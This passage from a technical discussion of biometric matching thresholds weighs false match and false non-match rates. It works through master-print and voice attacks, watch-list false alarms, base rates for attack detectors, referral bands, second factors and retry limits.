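Phone sensors are small, so a phone stores several partial prints of a finger and accepts a match with any of them. In this test each person had 12 partial prints. The second column of the table shows the chance that a stranger's print would match at least one of the 12, if the comparisons were independent. The last column is for a print that Bontrager and colleagues made for VeriFinger and then tried on a different matcher.

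| False match rate per comparison | Stranger's print, any of 12 | Synthetic print, VeriFinger | Synthetic print, Innovatrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 11.4% | 76.7% | 25.3% |

Storing 12 prints explains part of the attack's success, and the synthetic print multiplies the success rate by a further 7 to 19 on VeriFinger. Tightening the false match rate from 0.1% to 0.01% cut the number of people successfully attacked from 81 to four. NIST's guidelines now allow no rate looser than 0.01%, a setting Bontrager and colleagues thought unlikely because it would inconvenience genuine users.

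The two attacks differ mostly in whether the attacker gets feedback. FakeBob can keep altering a voice until the system accepts it, wherever the threshold is. A master print has to work the first time on a finger the attacker knows nothing about, so every reduction in the false match rate reduces the number of victims. Both attacks seek only false matches, so their results don't show how easily someone could avoid a match at the same thresholds. Setting a threshold for a system under attack requires the false match and false non-match rates, each measured with and without an attack, and published tests seldom give all four.

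### Which error does more harm?

A strict threshold suits a door or a phone, because a false match lets an intruder in, whereas an honest user who is rejected can usually try again. A strict threshold also helps against face morphing, in which somebody applies for a passport with a blend of two people's photographs so that both can use it. In the invented system, two strangers' embeddings are typically 1.4 apart, so a blend could lie about 0.7 from each. A threshold of 1.0 would accept both people, while one of 0.656 would probably reject them.

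On a watch list, the person whom the system is looking for wants a missed match. A strict threshold now works in the attacker's favour, since a smaller change is enough to escape. But a loose one produces false alarms about innocent people, and the number grows with the length of the list. If the list contains N people, the chance that a visitor who isn't on it matches somebody who is will be

1 − (1 − FMR)^N,

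where FMR is the false match rate for one comparison. When this chance is small, it is about N × FMR.

Grother gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and a false match rate of 1 in a million. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off an alarm, so 10,000 visitors a day will produce about five false alarms. With a list of 12 million people, the same formula predicts a false alarm for practically every search. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold, which makes evasion easier still. (Some algorithms don't follow the formula, and their false alarm rate stays roughly constant as the list grows.)

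NIST counts a watch-list search as a miss if the results don't include the right person's photograph with a score at or above the threshold. For an investigation, an owner can avoid such misses by setting no threshold and having a person review the top few candidates. That moves the risk of a false match to the reviewer, and Grother describes the cases of Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks, whom police wrongly arrested after face searches.

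With a phishing detector, as with a watch list, the attacker wants the system to miss a match. A false match blocks a legitimate site, which annoys users and may lead them to turn the detector off. Detectors that check whether an input fits the label a classifier gave it instead raise an alarm when the match fails, so the attacker needs a false match. A stricter threshold in these detectors catches more attacks but also rejects more clean inputs.

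### Rare attacks and false alarms

When attacks are rare, most alarms are false, as the example with the detector ContraNet showed. If a share p of inputs are attacks, the detection rate is d and the false alarm rate is a, then the share of alarms that are real is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·a).

If one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but also flags 1% of clean inputs, about one alarm in 110 is real. To make half of the alarms real without catching fewer attacks, the designer would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.009%. The false alarm rates reported for the adversarial image detectors were mostly between 2% and 10% in their main tests.

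A detector can still be worth running when few of its alarms are real, though. In the same example, each real attack caught comes with about 111 false alarms. If it costs a dollar to have a person handle each false alarm, the detector is worth running when it saves more than about $111 per attack stopped. Screening bank transfers would easily save that much, but screening uploads to a photo-tagging service wouldn't. The harder problem is that reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for every real one may stop looking carefully.

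The attacker also partly controls p. Attacks tend to come in bursts, and if one input in ten were malicious during a burst, 91% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A threshold that suits an ordinary week may be too lenient during a burst, so an owner who can detect one has reason to tighten the threshold temporarily. Attackers could exploit this by sending a burst of obvious attacks, which takes little effort, to make the system reject its own users.

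### Alternatives to a single threshold

One alternative is to add an "unsure" band, with a lower threshold for accepting a pair and a higher one for rejecting it. A person or another check decides the pairs in between. If the invented system accepts pairs up to 0.7, rejects those beyond 1.3 and refers the rest, the attacker's shift of 0.3 causes only 2.3% outright false matches and 0.4% outright missed ones. These are the honest rates at a threshold of 1.0, because the band extends exactly as far as the attack can move a distance. (The certificate D ≤ t − Lε gives a band of the same sort, but with a proof behind it.)

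The drawback is that the system refers 25% of honest matching pairs and 31% of honest non-matching pairs to a reviewer. It also refers more than 80% of attacked pairs, so security depends on the reviewer. Changes too small for people to notice won't mislead a reviewer. But people also make mistakes on honest pairs, and Grother reports that algorithms are far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces. A referral band may therefore suit ballots and logos better than border gates.

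Election software already uses human review in this way. *iOCR* (2022), a system for counting printed ballots, compares each line of scanned text with the possible choices using two similarity measures, and sends the line to a person if they give different best matches. *MarkMatch* (2025), the original paper on the ballot-mark network, describes a display of the five closest marks to each query for a person to inspect. Reviewers can catch a false match there, but they are unlikely to notice a match that an attack has pushed out of the top five, because the display doesn't include it.

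Storing several references also changes the error rates. If a match with any one of 12 prints is enough, each comparison needs a false match rate of about 1 in 120,000 to keep the overall rate at 1 in 10,000. The designer could instead require two matches out of 12. At a false match rate of 0.1% per comparison, and assuming independence, a stranger would then pass about once in 15,000 tries instead of once in 84. The gain against a master print would be smaller, because partial prints of one finger overlap and a pattern that matches one may well match its neighbour.

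Per-user thresholds can be stricter for people who are easier to recognise. If one user's photographs had a mean distance of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a threshold of 0.7 would cause only 2.3% missed matches for that user, compared with 25% for the average user. But a handful of enrolment photographs is too few to estimate a user's mean and standard deviation reliably, and faces change. In Grother's figures, one algorithm missed 15.5% of women whom it had enrolled as young teenagers ten years earlier. Attackers who can choose their victim would also look for the account with the loosest threshold. NIST's guidelines rule out one version of the idea, changing the threshold for each demographic group, as infeasible.

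The most effective addition is probably a second factor. NIST allows biometrics only together with a physical authenticator, such as a security key or a registered phone. If an attack on the face matcher succeeds 31% of the time and one attacker in 1,000 has also stolen the key, about three attackers in 10,000 get in. Multiplying the two rates this way is valid only if the two events are independent. Somebody who steals a phone and then attacks its face lock already has the second factor, so the face lock has to stop them by itself.

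Limits on retries matter for the same reason. NIST allows five consecutive failures, or ten if the system checks for masks and photographs, before it requires delays of at least 30 seconds. After at most 50 or 100 failures, the system has to switch biometric login off. A stranger with a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt would pass within 50 attempts about 0.5% of the time. An attacker whose masks pass 7% of the time would succeed within ten attempts about half the time, if each attempt were independent. (A mask that fails once will probably fail again, so the true figure for a single mask is lower.)

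Five attempts can be enough to fool a fingerprint matcher. *A Novel Approach for Partial Fingerprint Identification to Mitigate MasterPrint Generation* (2019) describes earlier work in which the five best master prints matched 26% of users in one set of partial prints and 65% in another. The voice attack FakeBob needed an average of 1,900 to 4,300 queries when it had to pick out one of five enrolled speakers, far more than any limit on attempts allows. Attackers can get around the limit by preparing the voice on a substitute system. In tests by Chen and colleagues, voices made this way fooled most of the other systems between 34% and 68% of the time. NIST's guidelines don't allow voice comparison for logging in at any threshold.
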